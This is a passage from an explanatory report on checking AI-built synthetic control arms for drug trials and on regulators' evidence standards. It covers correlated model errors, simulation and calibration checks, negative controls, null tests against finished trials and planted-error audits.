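Those two correlations come from the team's experiments with 15 openly available models, which judged whether short statements were true. The higher figure is for models from the same family, such as two versions from one developer, and the lower one is for models from different families. The team obtained both by applying a simple classifier to the models' internal activity. Mixing families made mistakes less correlated, but it only slightly reduced how often both models accepted a false statement, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. When the team used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the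 statements that both models accepted were false.

Using more capable models does not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

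These experiments all used short statements or questions with fixed answers, and nobody seems to have measured how often two agents make the same mistake when building a control arm. A sponsor can still reduce the risk of shared mistakes by giving the second programmer different information. Someone who starts from the clinical question and a description of how patients reach treatment is more likely to notice the three-month wait than someone who starts from the same ambiguous sentence the first programmer used.

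### What a formal proof can establish

A formal proof shows that code meets a precise specification for every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs it runs. The programmer writes the specification and the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each logical step. A proof could show that every patient in the control group meets every entry criterion, that no patient appears twice, and that row order never changes the result. Comparing two programs can miss a bug they share, but neither program would have a valid proof if the specification excludes that bug.

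The specification for the useless drug might be: "For each patient, subtract the date of diagnosis from the date of death. Report the difference between the two group averages." Even with a valid proof that the agent's code does this correctly for every possible dataset, the drug would still seem to add three months.

A better specification would require follow-up to start on the day a patient joins a group. No one could then prove the agent's code correct, but whoever wrote that specification would already have understood the problem. Choosing the question is a judgement about medicine and causes that comes before the proof. A proof about code also cannot show that the registry recorded the right dates or that its patients resemble the trial's.

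In its draft guidance on AI, the FDA asks separately for error-free code and for agreement between predictions and independent data. A formal proof could help show that the code is free of errors, but not that the predictions agree with independent data.

### Simulated data with a known answer

A reviewer can also run the agent's code on simulated patients for whom the right answer is known. For the useless drug, the simulation gives each patient a random time of death, averaging 10 months after diagnosis. Only patients still alive at 3 months can start the drug, which has no effect on when they die.

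The agent's code should find no effect, but across many simulated datasets with 100 treated and 1,000 untreated patients, it would report an average gain of 3 months. About 82% of the datasets would give a statistically significant benefit, when only about 5% should.

However, if the simulation starts treatment on the day of diagnosis, there is no wait between diagnosis and treatment, so the agent's code estimates an average effect of zero and passes the check. An agent that writes both the analysis and the simulation could easily make this mistake, because it has already overlooked the wait in the analysis.

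A reviewer can avoid the problem, even without suspecting a specific error, by copying the pattern of dates in the real data into the simulation. If every treated patient in the trial took the first dose at least 3 months after diagnosis, then every treated patient in the simulation will too. More generally, the simulation should come from someone who knows how patients reach treatment and did not write the analysis.

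The reviewer should also simulate a drug that works, because code that always reports zero would pass every test that uses a drug with no effect. If the drug adds 2 months, the correct answer is 2, but the agent's code reports 5.

Known-answer tests can find errors in eligibility, units, dropout and statistical formulas. They miss problems in the real data that the simulation leaves out, such as a registry whose patients have a worse prognosis for reasons nobody recorded.

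### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian analyses, such as those that borrow outside controls, produce a posterior, which is a range of plausible values with a probability for each. Simulation-based calibration tests whether the analysis code calculates posteriors correctly.

1. Draw a "true" drug effect at random from the prior, the distribution the analysis starts with.
2. Simulate a dataset with that effect, using the model's own assumptions.
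3. Run the analysis on the dataset and draw 99 values from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 values are below the true effect. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat the procedure, perhaps 1,000 times.

If the code is correct, each rank is equally likely:

P(rank = r) = 1/100 for r = 0, 1, …, 99.

For any given dataset, the true effect and the 99 posterior values all come from the same distribution, so the true effect is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. A chart of 1,000 ranks should therefore be roughly flat, with each rank appearing about 10 times.

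The shape of the chart helps identify an error. A hump in the middle means the analysis overstates its uncertainty, and a U shape means it understates it (*Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration*, 2025). Suppose an analysis treats 10,000 generated records as real patients and reports a posterior about a tenth as wide as it should be. The true value would then fall below or above all 99 posterior values about 80% of the time, instead of 2%, and the chart would have a tall bar at each end.

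The choice of quantity to rank also matters, according to *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022). A program that ignores the data and returns the prior can pass when the true effect is ranked, because the true effect and the 99 values all come from the prior and the true effect is equally likely to take any rank. Ranking a quantity that depends on both the effect and the data can expose the error. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) extends the idea to results calculated after the model has run, which could include months of survival gained.

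*Discriminative Calibration* (Yao and Domke, 2023) adds that ranks make it hard to examine how quantities vary together, and that checking many quantities raises the chance of a false alarm. It proposes training a classifier to look for any difference between the true and posterior values.

None of these refinements would expose the three-month error. The agent's model assumes the two groups differ only in whether they took the drug, and step 2 simulates data in which this is true. The simulated patients have no wait, so a correctly coded analysis produces a flat chart. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), which introduced the method under this name, limits its conclusions to the computation. A known-answer test can also find errors in the agent's assumptions, because the reviewer's simulation does not have to share them.

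### Changes with a predictable effect

Even when nobody knows the right answer, a reviewer may know how a change in the data should affect it. Software engineers call checking for the expected effect metamorphic testing. The table shows such checks for the nerve disease trial and, in its last row, for the useless drug.

| Change to the data | Correct response | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
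| Shuffle the rows | No change | The code picks a patient's "first" record by its position in the file |
| Store registry times in years instead of months, and update the label | No change | The code ignores units |
| Change whether registry patients used a wheelchair after entry | No change | The entry criteria use later information |
| Add 5 points to treated patients' 6-month and 12-month scores | The effect rises by 5 points | The code adjusts for the 6-month score and removes part of the effect |
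| Delete untreated patients who died before they could have started the drug | No change | Follow-up starts too early |

The last change cuts the useless drug's apparent benefit from 3 months to zero. A correct analysis would compare patients who were alive at 3 months, so deleting earlier deaths would not affect it. A reviewer would probably try this only after thinking about the wait.

A more common test shuffles the labels "treated" and "untreated" among all the patients, which should make any effect disappear. The agent's analysis passes, because shuffling also spreads the early deaths evenly between the groups.

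Reviewers can use the same approach on AI checkers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so reviewers can detect the error without knowing which statement is false. An AI checker could likewise judge the statements "follow-up starts when patients join their group" and "follow-up starts before some patients join their group". The test misses a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

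### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is something the drug cannot affect. The reviewer repeats the analysis with this outcome in place of the real one, and any apparent effect suggests that the comparison is biased.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control outcome used to detect bias. The treatment must not cause the outcome, and the outcome must share the sources of bias that threaten the main result. The paper recommends listing those sources first, searching drug labels and earlier studies for candidate outcomes, checking each candidate against both conditions, and deciding in advance what will count as no effect.

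The second condition is harder to meet. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, a comparison of liver cancer treatments, used knee osteoarthritis as the outcome for this check. That might reveal that one group was older or saw doctors more often, but is less likely to reveal a difference in the severity of the cancer.

Broken wrists would be a poor choice for the useless drug. A patient can break a wrist during the three-month wait and still start the drug, so the monthly fracture rate is the same in both groups and the analysis passes despite its error. Accidental deaths would be better, because nobody who dies during the wait can enter the treated group. The treated group's monthly rate of accidental deaths would be 10/13, or 77%, of the registry's, which would point to an error because no cancer or heart drug should prevent accidents. But if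 accidents cause 2% of deaths, there would be about 2 accidental deaths among the treated patients and 20 in the registry, far too few to tell 77% from 100%.

Large databases let researchers test many negative controls at once. Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, ran 11,716 comparisons of blood pressure drugs across nine databases, using outcomes that the drugs should not affect. About 5% should have found a significant difference by chance. The table shows how the results changed when the team kept only the analyses that met standards set in advance.

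| Analyses kept | Share of all analyses | Wrongly found an effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 15.2% |
| Every recorded characteristic balanced between groups | 42.0% | 11.0% |
| At least half the patients plausible candidates for either drug | 23.8% | 4.7% |
| All five standards met | 13.9% | 3.9% |

Many studies report balance on recorded characteristics as their main safeguard, but analyses with this balance still produced twice as many false findings as they should have. Requiring enough similar patients in both groups worked much better, but ruled out three-quarters of the analyses. That standard may be even harder to meet with external controls, because people who volunteer for a trial of a new drug can differ greatly from those in a registry.

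Conover and colleagues propose that analysts see a study's main result only if the study meets the standards. Analysts who have already seen an attractive result can be tempted to excuse a failed check. An agent's software could enforce this rule by keeping the drug's estimated effect in a file that the agent cannot open until the study passes the checks.

Researchers can also use negative controls to correct a result. They estimate the typical size and direction of the controls' errors, then shift and widen the main result's confidence interval to account for them. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 negative controls were significant at a strict threshold, where chance would usually produce none. None remained significant after the correction, and neither did an apparent link between stress and one of the skin diseases.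 The correction was based on these same 22 controls, so their improvement is not independent evidence that it worked. The method also assumes that the main result is subject to the same range of errors as the controls.

As with simulated data, a method that always finds no effect would pass a test that uses only negative controls. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* therefore started with 160 negative controls and created versions of each with effects of 1.5, 2 and 4. It shifted the statistical result after the analysis instead of adding events to patients' records, so these versions could not test how the code handles extra events.

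### Null tests against finished trials

The most direct test of a synthetic control arm uses a finished randomised trial. The reviewer sets aside the treated patients and compares the trial's real control group with the synthetic one. Neither group received the drug, so the true difference is zero.

This test exposes the agent's error if patients in the finished trial also waited 3 months after diagnosis to enroll. The control patients all survived the wait, so the agent's code shows placebo extending life by 3 months. If the finished trial enrolled people on the day of diagnosis, the code shows no difference and passes. The reviewer therefore needs a finished trial whose patients entered it in much the same way as those in the new trial.

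Bertolini and colleagues, who work for Unlearn, ran null tests with two finished trials. One tested celecoxib in about 300 people with ALS, and the other tested coenzyme Q10 in about 600 people with Huntington's disease. They compared matching, weighting, digital twins, and digital twins combined with weighting.

The combined method uses outside patients to correct the twins' predictions. Suppose treated patients in the nerve disease trial lose 10 points and the twins predict a loss of 13, an apparent benefit of 3. The twins also predict a loss of 13 for the weighted registry patients, who actually lose 11. Subtracting this 2-point error leaves an estimated benefit of 1 point. In large samples, the method gives the right answer if either the twin model or the weighting is correct, provided the data record every characteristic that matters.

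The table shows the average size of the error, as a percentage of the outcome's standard deviation. The averages also include a second test, in which the team compared each trial's treated group with outside controls and checked the result against the trial's randomised result.

| Finished trial | Matching | Weighting | Twins alone | Twins and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | about 11% | about 11% | about 11% | about 6% |
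| Huntington's disease | 20–23% | 20–23% | about 14% | about 14% |

Most of the confidence intervals included zero, so chance could explain much of the error. With 100 patients, even an unbiased method would typically miss by about 8% of a standard deviation. But errors of this size can still matter. If the nerve disease score has a standard deviation of 10 points, 14% of that is 1.4 points, more than the drug's true benefit.

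The team then made the task harder by removing many of the outside patients who most resembled the trial's patients. Errors grew for every method, but they grew least when the twins were used alone. This finding favours Unlearn's product, and outside groups could test whether it holds in other trials.

In *Constructing an External Control Arm Using the French REALYSA Cohort*, Febvey‐Combes, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Hodgkin lymphoma. They compared 410 trial patients with 191 patients in routine care who had received the same treatment, which the trial had helped to establish as standard. After weighting, the trial patients' rate of progression or death was 0.98 times that of the routine-care patients. The 95% confidence interval was 0.59 to 1.62, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 41% lower to 62% higher. The ratio was already close to 1 before weighting,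 at 0.89, so this was an easy test of the weighting.

That study also had a possible time-zero problem. It included routine-care patients only if they had a scan after two rounds of chemotherapy, which excluded anyone who died before then. The team repeated the analysis with follow-up starting at the scan in both groups and got a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.51. This suggests that the scan requirement did not create the agreement. Febvey‐Combes and colleagues say their results support "compatibility (rather than validation)", because the study was too small to show that the groups were equivalent. They also cite a review of six similar cancer studies, most of which found good agreement. Where the outside controls did not match, it was mainly because the data lacked important entry criteria or confounders.

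Even a modest mismatch between control groups can affect a trial's result. In the leukaemia study *Feasibility of a prospective real-time monitoring system capturing real-world data*, two-year survival was 13% in the treated group, 23% in the trial's randomised controls and 18% in matched patients from routine care. The treatment therefore looked 10 percentage points worse against the randomised controls but only 5 points worse against the matched patients. With 70 randomised controls and 51 matched patients, chance could easily explain the difference between the two control groups.

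*Digital Twins for Clinical Development* warns that a model can predict well on past data and still be biased in the current trial. A sponsor that passes a null test therefore still has to argue that the new trial resembles the old one.

### Planted errors

A sponsor can also test the reviewers. Someone plants errors in a copy of the analysis, tells no one where they are, and gives the copy to the people or AI systems that will do the checking. If the reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Narrowing that interval to about 5 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 250 planted errors.

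The share of planted errors that a review finds can be used to estimate roughly how many genuine errors remain. If a review finds 80% of the planted errors and also finds 8 genuine ones, there were probably about 8/0.8 = 10 genuine errors, which leaves 2. This works only if the genuine errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

The 80% applies only to the kinds of error that someone planted. Suppose 16 of the 20 were wrong percentages and 4 were wrong starting dates, and the reviewers found all the wrong percentages but none of the wrong dates. Their overall rate would be 80%, but their rate for wrong starting dates, the error that made a useless drug look effective, would be zero. A test for control arms should therefore include mistakes in eligibility, units, time zero, dropout and the estimand, and report a separate rate for each.

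Lu and colleagues used this method to compare their tool with people. They generated ten sets of tables for a simulated lung cancer trial and planted 15 errors in each. Seven statisticians each checked one set, taking between 15 minutes and about an hour. They found 47% of the errors on average, and individual rates ranged from 20% to 67%. Only about half of the problems they flagged were planted errors. The tool missed one error across all ten sets when it used a language model to match the labels.

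The comparison favours the tool because the team planted only the kinds of error that the tool had rules for. The statisticians also had much less time than a full independent reprogramming would take. Still, the results suggest that an hour of expert reading is a weak safeguard against numerical errors, and that programs should check for them.

Planted errors could also help sponsors meet FDA's request to evaluate a person and an AI system as a team. A sponsor could give the same altered analyses to the person alone, the AI alone and both together. If the AI misses a wrong starting date and the person accepts its answer, the pair will do no better on that error than the AI alone.

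## How much evidence should a decision require?

Null tests might show that a synthetic control arm is typically wrong by about 3 points. People who accept that figure can still disagree about whether to approve a drug based on the comparison. Some would keep randomisation as the default and make exceptions only for very large effects in a disease with a predictable course. Others would accept more uncertainty when a disease is rare and fatal, and confirm the benefit after approval. Still others would accept any model that tests show has a small enough error for its context of use.

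### Randomise unless the effect is dramatic

IQWiG is the German institute that advises on which drugs public health insurers should pay for. Its *General Methods* (2025) describes randomised drug trials as usually feasible and allows other designs only in justified exceptional cases. The main exception is a "dramatic effect", which requires an almost certain disease course, no existing treatment that changes it, and clearly better outcomes for patients on the new treatment. Insulin for type 1 diabetes is the standard example.

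As a guide, IQWiG looks for a relative risk above 10 and a p-value below 1%. The relative risk threshold comes from simulations in which confounding alone could not plausibly explain a relative risk once it reached 5 to 10. Cerliponase alfa would just pass at 96 weeks, when 11 of 17 untreated children and 1 of 17 treated children had had a major loss of movement, a relative risk of 11. At 48 weeks, the relative risk was 4, too low to pass.

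IQWiG does not generally lower its standard of evidence for rare diseases. It argues that patients with rare diseases also have a right to the most reliable information possible, and that non-randomised studies need more patients than randomised ones because they must adjust for confounders. In small populations, it may accept a p-value of up to 10% if the investigators justify this in advance. It concedes that demanding a parallel control group may be inappropriate for extremely rare diseases. Japan's drug regulator, PMDA, also reserves external controls for diseases with a predictable course, where randomisation is difficult and the factors that affect progression are well known.

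Most useful drugs do not have dramatic effects. If a drug halves the death rate, the relative risk of death without it is only 2. For smaller effects, IQWiG recommends a "shifted null hypothesis", which requires the confidence interval to exclude both zero benefit and a small benefit that bias could have produced. European guidelines for joint drug assessments promote the same test. Aballéa, Toumi and colleagues (2026) call its threshold arbitrary in *Between Rigor and Relevance*. For example, a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.85 and a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.99 would pass the usual test but fail if the interval had to exclude 0.90, and the guidelines give no reason for choosing 0.90 or any other number. Several of these critics work at private firms, but IQWiG also acknowledges that no scientific standard exists for the threshold.

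The critics prefer methods such as the E-value, which is the weakest association an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away. For a relative risk R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

Treating the hazard ratio as a relative risk and inverting it gives R = 1/0.85 = 1.18 and an E-value of 1.63. The E-value for the upper end of the interval, 0.99, is only 1.11, so a very weak confounder could make the result non-significant. The example looks fragile by either method. The usual test also has a threshold, 1.00, which assumes that the bias is exactly zero and is harder to defend than 0.90. In comments to EMA, IQWiG (2025) accepted quantitative bias assessment as an alternative to the shifted test.

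Another argument for randomisation is that large effects need only small trials. If a drug cuts deaths from 50% to 25%, a randomised trial of about 116 patients has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This argument applies only if the sponsor can recruit that many patients.

### Accept more uncertainty for rare and fatal diseases

Patient groups object to having to prove that a randomised trial is impossible. Haystack Project, a coalition of such groups, asked FDA to drop this starting point for rare diseases in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (April 2026). It wants the agency to consider whether a proposed design can produce convincing evidence in the disease concerned, with advice from clinicians, researchers and patients who know the disease. More than 160 rare disease groups signed the petition, according to Inside Health Policy's *Haystack Project petitions FDA to adopt context-driven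 evidence approach for rare therapies*.

Haystack says it is not asking for a lower standard. US law requires evidence that would persuade qualified experts but does not prescribe a trial design. Others go further. DIA Global Forum's *Developing Drugs for Rare Diseases* calls the randomised trial with a p-value below 0.05 "not fit for purpose" when few patients are available. USC Schaeffer Center's *Advance Innovation for Rare Disease* (2025) stresses that patients who cannot get the treatment in a study could die while waiting years for a trial to finish.

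FDA has moved some way towards this view. In October 2026, it began work on a framework that takes account of the evidence sponsors can realistically generate in small populations (FDA, 2026). A February draft offers treatments that target the specific cause of a disease a route to full approval without a randomised trial (HHS, *FDA Launches Framework for Accelerating Development of Individualized Therapies for Ultra-Rare Diseases*, 2026). The draft leaves the legal standard unchanged (JD Supra, *New Frontier*).

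The case for this position is statistical as well as humanitarian. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A sponsor can randomise half of the available patients to placebo, or treat everyone and compare them with a very large outside group. The table gives the standard error of the estimated effect for each design. The last column gives the standard deviation of systematic errors at which the two designs are equally accurate.

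| Patients available | Half randomised to placebo | All treated, unbiased outside controls | Systematic error that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

A typical bias of 1 point makes outside controls the worse choice in a trial of 1,000 patients. In a trial of 20, even a 3-point bias is tolerable by comparison, but neither design can detect a modest benefit with so few patients.

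Biases are often larger in rare diseases too. Haystack cites variable progression and scarce data on untreated patients as obstacles to randomised trials, but both also make an external control group less reliable. NORD (2023), a US federation of patient groups, cited earlier regulatory advice that external controls suit well-understood diseases, which is close to IQWiG's view. Haystack says FDA should weigh the reliability of the external data disease by disease, which could lead it to reject an external control as well as accept one.

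### Judge any model by its tested error

The risk-based approach of V&V 40 and M15 implies that digital twins could replace a placebo group if tests showed the twins were accurate enough.

At EMA's November 2025 workshop, Ruthanna Davi argued from three cancer case studies that sponsors can reduce selection and confounding biases enough for external controls to mimic randomised ones. Davi works for Medidata, which helps sponsors build such controls. The developers of the diabetes simulator were more cautious and did not regard simulation as a substitute for clinical trials.

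A model's error is easiest to measure in diseases that already have randomised trials, but sponsors most want to use models where such trials are difficult. Workshop participants asked whether methods that succeed in well-studied diseases would also work in others. A modeller can argue that every regulator has to extrapolate, and that testing a model in several diseases at least shows how much its error varies. This argument holds only if the new disease is similar enough to the tested ones that the model's error there could plausibly fall in the same range.

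### Adding past errors to the standard error

Suppose a synthetic control arm gives an estimated benefit of 5 points with a standard error of 2. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so p is about 0.01 if chance is the only source of error.

Now suppose that the same method has been wrong in past null tests by amounts centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points after removing chance. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add:

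√(2² + 3²) = 3.6.

The estimate is now 5/3.6 = 1.4 standard errors from zero, and p is about 0.17. The 95% interval, which was about 1 to 9 points, widens to about −2 to 12. This result would not be significant even at the 10% level that IQWiG may allow in small populations.

Even with an unlimited number of patients, the standard error would still be 3 points and p would be about 0.10. Any benefit smaller than 5.9 points would remain non-significant.

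The null test results also include chance error, which the analyst has to separate from systematic error. If each test had a standard error of 2 points and the results have a standard deviation of 3.6, the systematic error has a standard deviation of about √(3.6² − 2²) = 3. Adding the full 3.6 to the new trial's standard error would count chance twice. If the past errors average 1 point in the drug's favour, the analyst first subtracts 1 point from the estimated benefit.

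A correction based on only a few null tests is uncertain. With ten null tests, the 95% interval for the scatter of 3.6 runs from about 2.5 to 6.6, and the p-value for the new drug could be from 0.04 to 0.45. A sponsor with three null tests has little basis for a precise correction, but omitting the correction means assuming that the systematic error is zero. Participants at the EMA workshop described measuring this extra uncertainty as an unsolved problem. This kind of calibration has been proposed, but regulators do not require it.

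### Tipping-point analysis

A tipping-point analysis measures how wrong the control group would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In the same example, the ordinary 95% interval starts at 5 − 1.96 × 2 = 1.1 points. If the trial's patients would have fared 1.1 points better without the drug than the controls did, the result stops being significant, and at 5 points the whole benefit disappears. Past errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the chance of an error of at least 1.1 points in the drug's favour is 36%, and of at least 5 points about 5%.

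Without a record of past errors, the sponsor can calculate how different the control group and trial patients would have to be to produce an error as large as the tipping point. Suppose fast decliners lose 10 points a year more than slow decliners. If the share of fast decliners were 11 percentage points higher in the control group than in the trial, that would be enough to create a 1.1-point error. In the earlier example, 60% of registry patients and 20% of trial patients were fast decliners, which would create a 4-point error.

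Statisticians have developed versions of quantitative bias analysis for harder cases. *Quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in unanchored population-adjusted indirect comparisons* provides graphs for comparisons in which the outside study did not report an important characteristic. *Flexible quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in subject-level indirect treatment comparisons* covers survival data when the hazard ratio changes over time.

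The 36-month AMT-130 results announced in 2025 have a tipping point of about 0.4 points on the composite score. Switching to another release of the registry later changed the 48-month result for the controls by about 0.3 points, so an error large enough to reach the tipping point is plausible.

A sponsor that sees the tipping point first can always argue that an error so large is implausible, so it is safer to write down the largest plausible error before the analysis. The sponsor can do this by using a shifted null hypothesis and testing whether the benefit exceeds that error.

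### Four decisions compared

In the table, the third column summarises existing guidance, some of it still in draft, and the last column contains proposals.

| Decision | Main cost of an error | Existing guidance | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a drug candidate | A drug that works is lost, and nobody finds out | Normally none, because the company decides | Dated probability forecasts that beat the base rate, and trials of a few drugs predicted to fail |
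| Designing a trial | The trial is too small or tests the wrong dose | M15: state the context of use and risk, and test the assumptions | Simulate the trial across the range of the model's past errors |
| Shrinking a control group | The trial misses a real effect or, with borrowed outcomes, finds a false one | EMA on PROCOVA: test on independent data, allow for uncertainty and keep enough patients to assess safety | Discount borrowed patients according to past errors |
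| Approving without randomised controls | Patients receive a useless or harmful drug | FDA's draft: choose controls in advance, show that groups are comparable and prefer large effects | Calibrated interval, tipping point and a confirmatory trial already enrolling |

Whether to drop a drug candidate depends on its chance of success, the cost of the trial, and the value of success. If a trial costs $100 million and success would be worth $500 million, the trial is worth running when the chance of success exceeds 20%. Suppose a model gives each drug in a group a 15% chance, but 25% of them would succeed. Dropping them costs the company an average of 0.25 × 500 − 100 = $25 million per drug, not counting what patients lose. The model therefore has to be most accurate near the 20% threshold. It matters little whether it distinguishes a 60% chance from an 80% one, because the trial is worth running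 in both cases.

A simulation used to **design a trial** can have larger errors, because the trial itself will test the drug. Suppose the simulation predicts a standard deviation of 10 points and the real figure is 12. A trial planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect then has only about a 65% chance. The sponsor can check the standard deviation partway through, without comparing the groups' results, and enrol more patients if necessary.

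**Shrinking a control group** requires more evidence if the sponsor borrows outcomes than if it only adjusts for predictions. Suppose the sponsor wants to borrow 80 outside controls from a source whose systematic errors have a standard deviation of 3. With a standard deviation of 10 between patients, the variance of their average is 10²/80 + 3² = 10.25. That is the same precision as

10²/10.25 ≈ 10

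randomised controls. Borrowing 8,000 outside patients instead would raise the figure only to 11. If the systematic errors had a standard deviation of 1, the original 80 would be worth about 44.

Deciding whether to approve a drug without randomised controls also means weighing the benefit of approving a drug that works against the harm of approving one that doesn't. If these are B and H, measured in the same units, approval does more good than harm on average when the probability that the drug works exceeds H/(B + H). If B is four times H, this threshold is 20%.

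If every effect size was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate with p = 0.17 corresponds to a 92% probability of some benefit. If earlier evidence suggested effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, the probability is 81%. Someone concerned with a fatal disease could therefore favour approval on a result that IQWiG would reject, even if both accept the same measured error.

But a useless drug can do harm beyond its side effects, because patients may forgo other trials and insurers may pay for it instead of for treatments that work. US law also requires substantial evidence of an effect, not just favourable odds. Even a tiny benefit would count as "some benefit" here, so a better calculation would use the probability of a benefit large enough to matter to patients.

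### Who should hold the test data?

Participants at the EMA workshop said that the best comparison data often come from the control arms of earlier trials, which outsiders cannot easily obtain. A developer that has such data may use the same data to build and test its model.

One proposal is for an independent body to hold control-arm data that no developer has seen. A sponsor would submit a locked model, and the body would run it and return the average error with a confidence interval. The body would also count submissions, because a developer that submits 20 versions and keeps the best no longer has an independent test. An AI agent building the control arm should also have no access to the test outcomes.

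A regulator, a university or a patient registry could be the holder. Haystack notes that patient organisations often develop the data on how a rare disease progresses. These organisations may also badly want a drug approved, so it would be better for someone else to run the test. Workshop participants more modestly suggested that independent committees oversee how sponsors choose outside data.

### What should sponsors and regulators disclose?

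In its draft guidance, FDA already asks sponsors to list the data sources they considered and to keep an audit trail. If a company withholds the full reports of important studies, IQWiG usually draws no overall conclusion and does not credit the drug with any advantage. IQWiG also wants adjustments for confounding to use individual patients' data, not published averages.

For modelled controls, the sponsor should also disclose every null test. Suppose the errors in ten tests have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the sponsor reports only the five tests with the smallest errors. Those five typically scatter by about 1.4 points, less than chance alone would produce, so the systematic error appears to be zero and the new drug's p-value returns to 0.01. The sponsor should report how many versions of the model it tried, which release of the registry it used, and both the ordinary and the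 calibrated intervals. If an agent did the work, reviewers also need its code and an independent log of its actions.

Haystack's proposed rule would also require disclosure from FDA. The written minutes of early meetings would record the agency's advice on the control group, outcomes and statistics, and explain how it considered the views of disease experts. That advice would inform FDA's later judgement of the study, as far as the information available at the time allowed. Such a record would have made FDA's reasons for changing its mind about AMT-130 easier to examine, though it would not have prevented the change.

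### When the confirmatory trial is late or negative

FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic (BioSpace, *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions*). It allows earlier approval based on a surrogate or intermediate outcome, and FDA normally requires a later trial to confirm the benefit. A 2022 law lets the agency require that this trial be under way before approval and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

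Withdrawal can still be slow. FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Amylyx, by contrast, had told FDA's advisers that it would withdraw Relyvrio, an ALS drug with full approval, if its next trial failed. It announced the withdrawal within a month of the negative result in 2024. Neither drug's approval relied mainly on an external control, but the cases suggest that a sponsor and a regulator should agree before a follow-up trial on what will happen if it fails.

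In Germany, by contrast, the committee that IQWiG advises can require companies to collect data from routine practice on drugs for rare diseases and drugs with conditional approval. The company submits interim results, and the committee can end the study early if it looks futile. The law limits these studies to non-randomised comparisons, so IQWiG applies a shifted null hypothesis, which tests whether the effect exceeds a set threshold rather than zero. The studies can detect a large benefit, but they may have the same biases as the original comparison.

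Recruiting for a confirmatory trial also becomes harder after approval, because patients can get the drug without risking assignment to the control group. According to secwatch.observer, uniQure plans to begin screening US patients for its AMT-130 trial by the end of 2026, a few months before FDA's target date for a decision. Requiring most participants to enrol before approval would protect the trial better but would delay access for everyone else.

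Under a stricter proposal, approval would expire on a fixed date unless the sponsor had delivered the results or FDA found a good reason for the delay. This would require the sponsor, rather than the regulator, to act. It would do less for a one-time treatment like AMT-130, because nobody can reverse the surgery or remove the therapy from patients already treated.

The response to a disappointing trial should depend on which benefits the trial rules out. Suppose FDA approved a drug because an external control suggested a 5-point benefit. If the confirmatory trial estimates 1 point with a standard error of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 4 and excludes the original 5 points. FDA would then have a strong case for withdrawal, unless a smaller benefit would also have justified approval. With a standard error of 3, the interval runs from about −5 to 7, which includes both no benefit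 and the original 5 points. The sponsor should make the trial large enough that an estimate this low would exclude the benefit that justified approval.

Either result also helps to test the method behind the synthetic control arm. The difference between the original 5-point estimate and the randomised estimate, after allowing for chance in both, should be added to the record of past errors that the next sponsor uses to calibrate its p-value.
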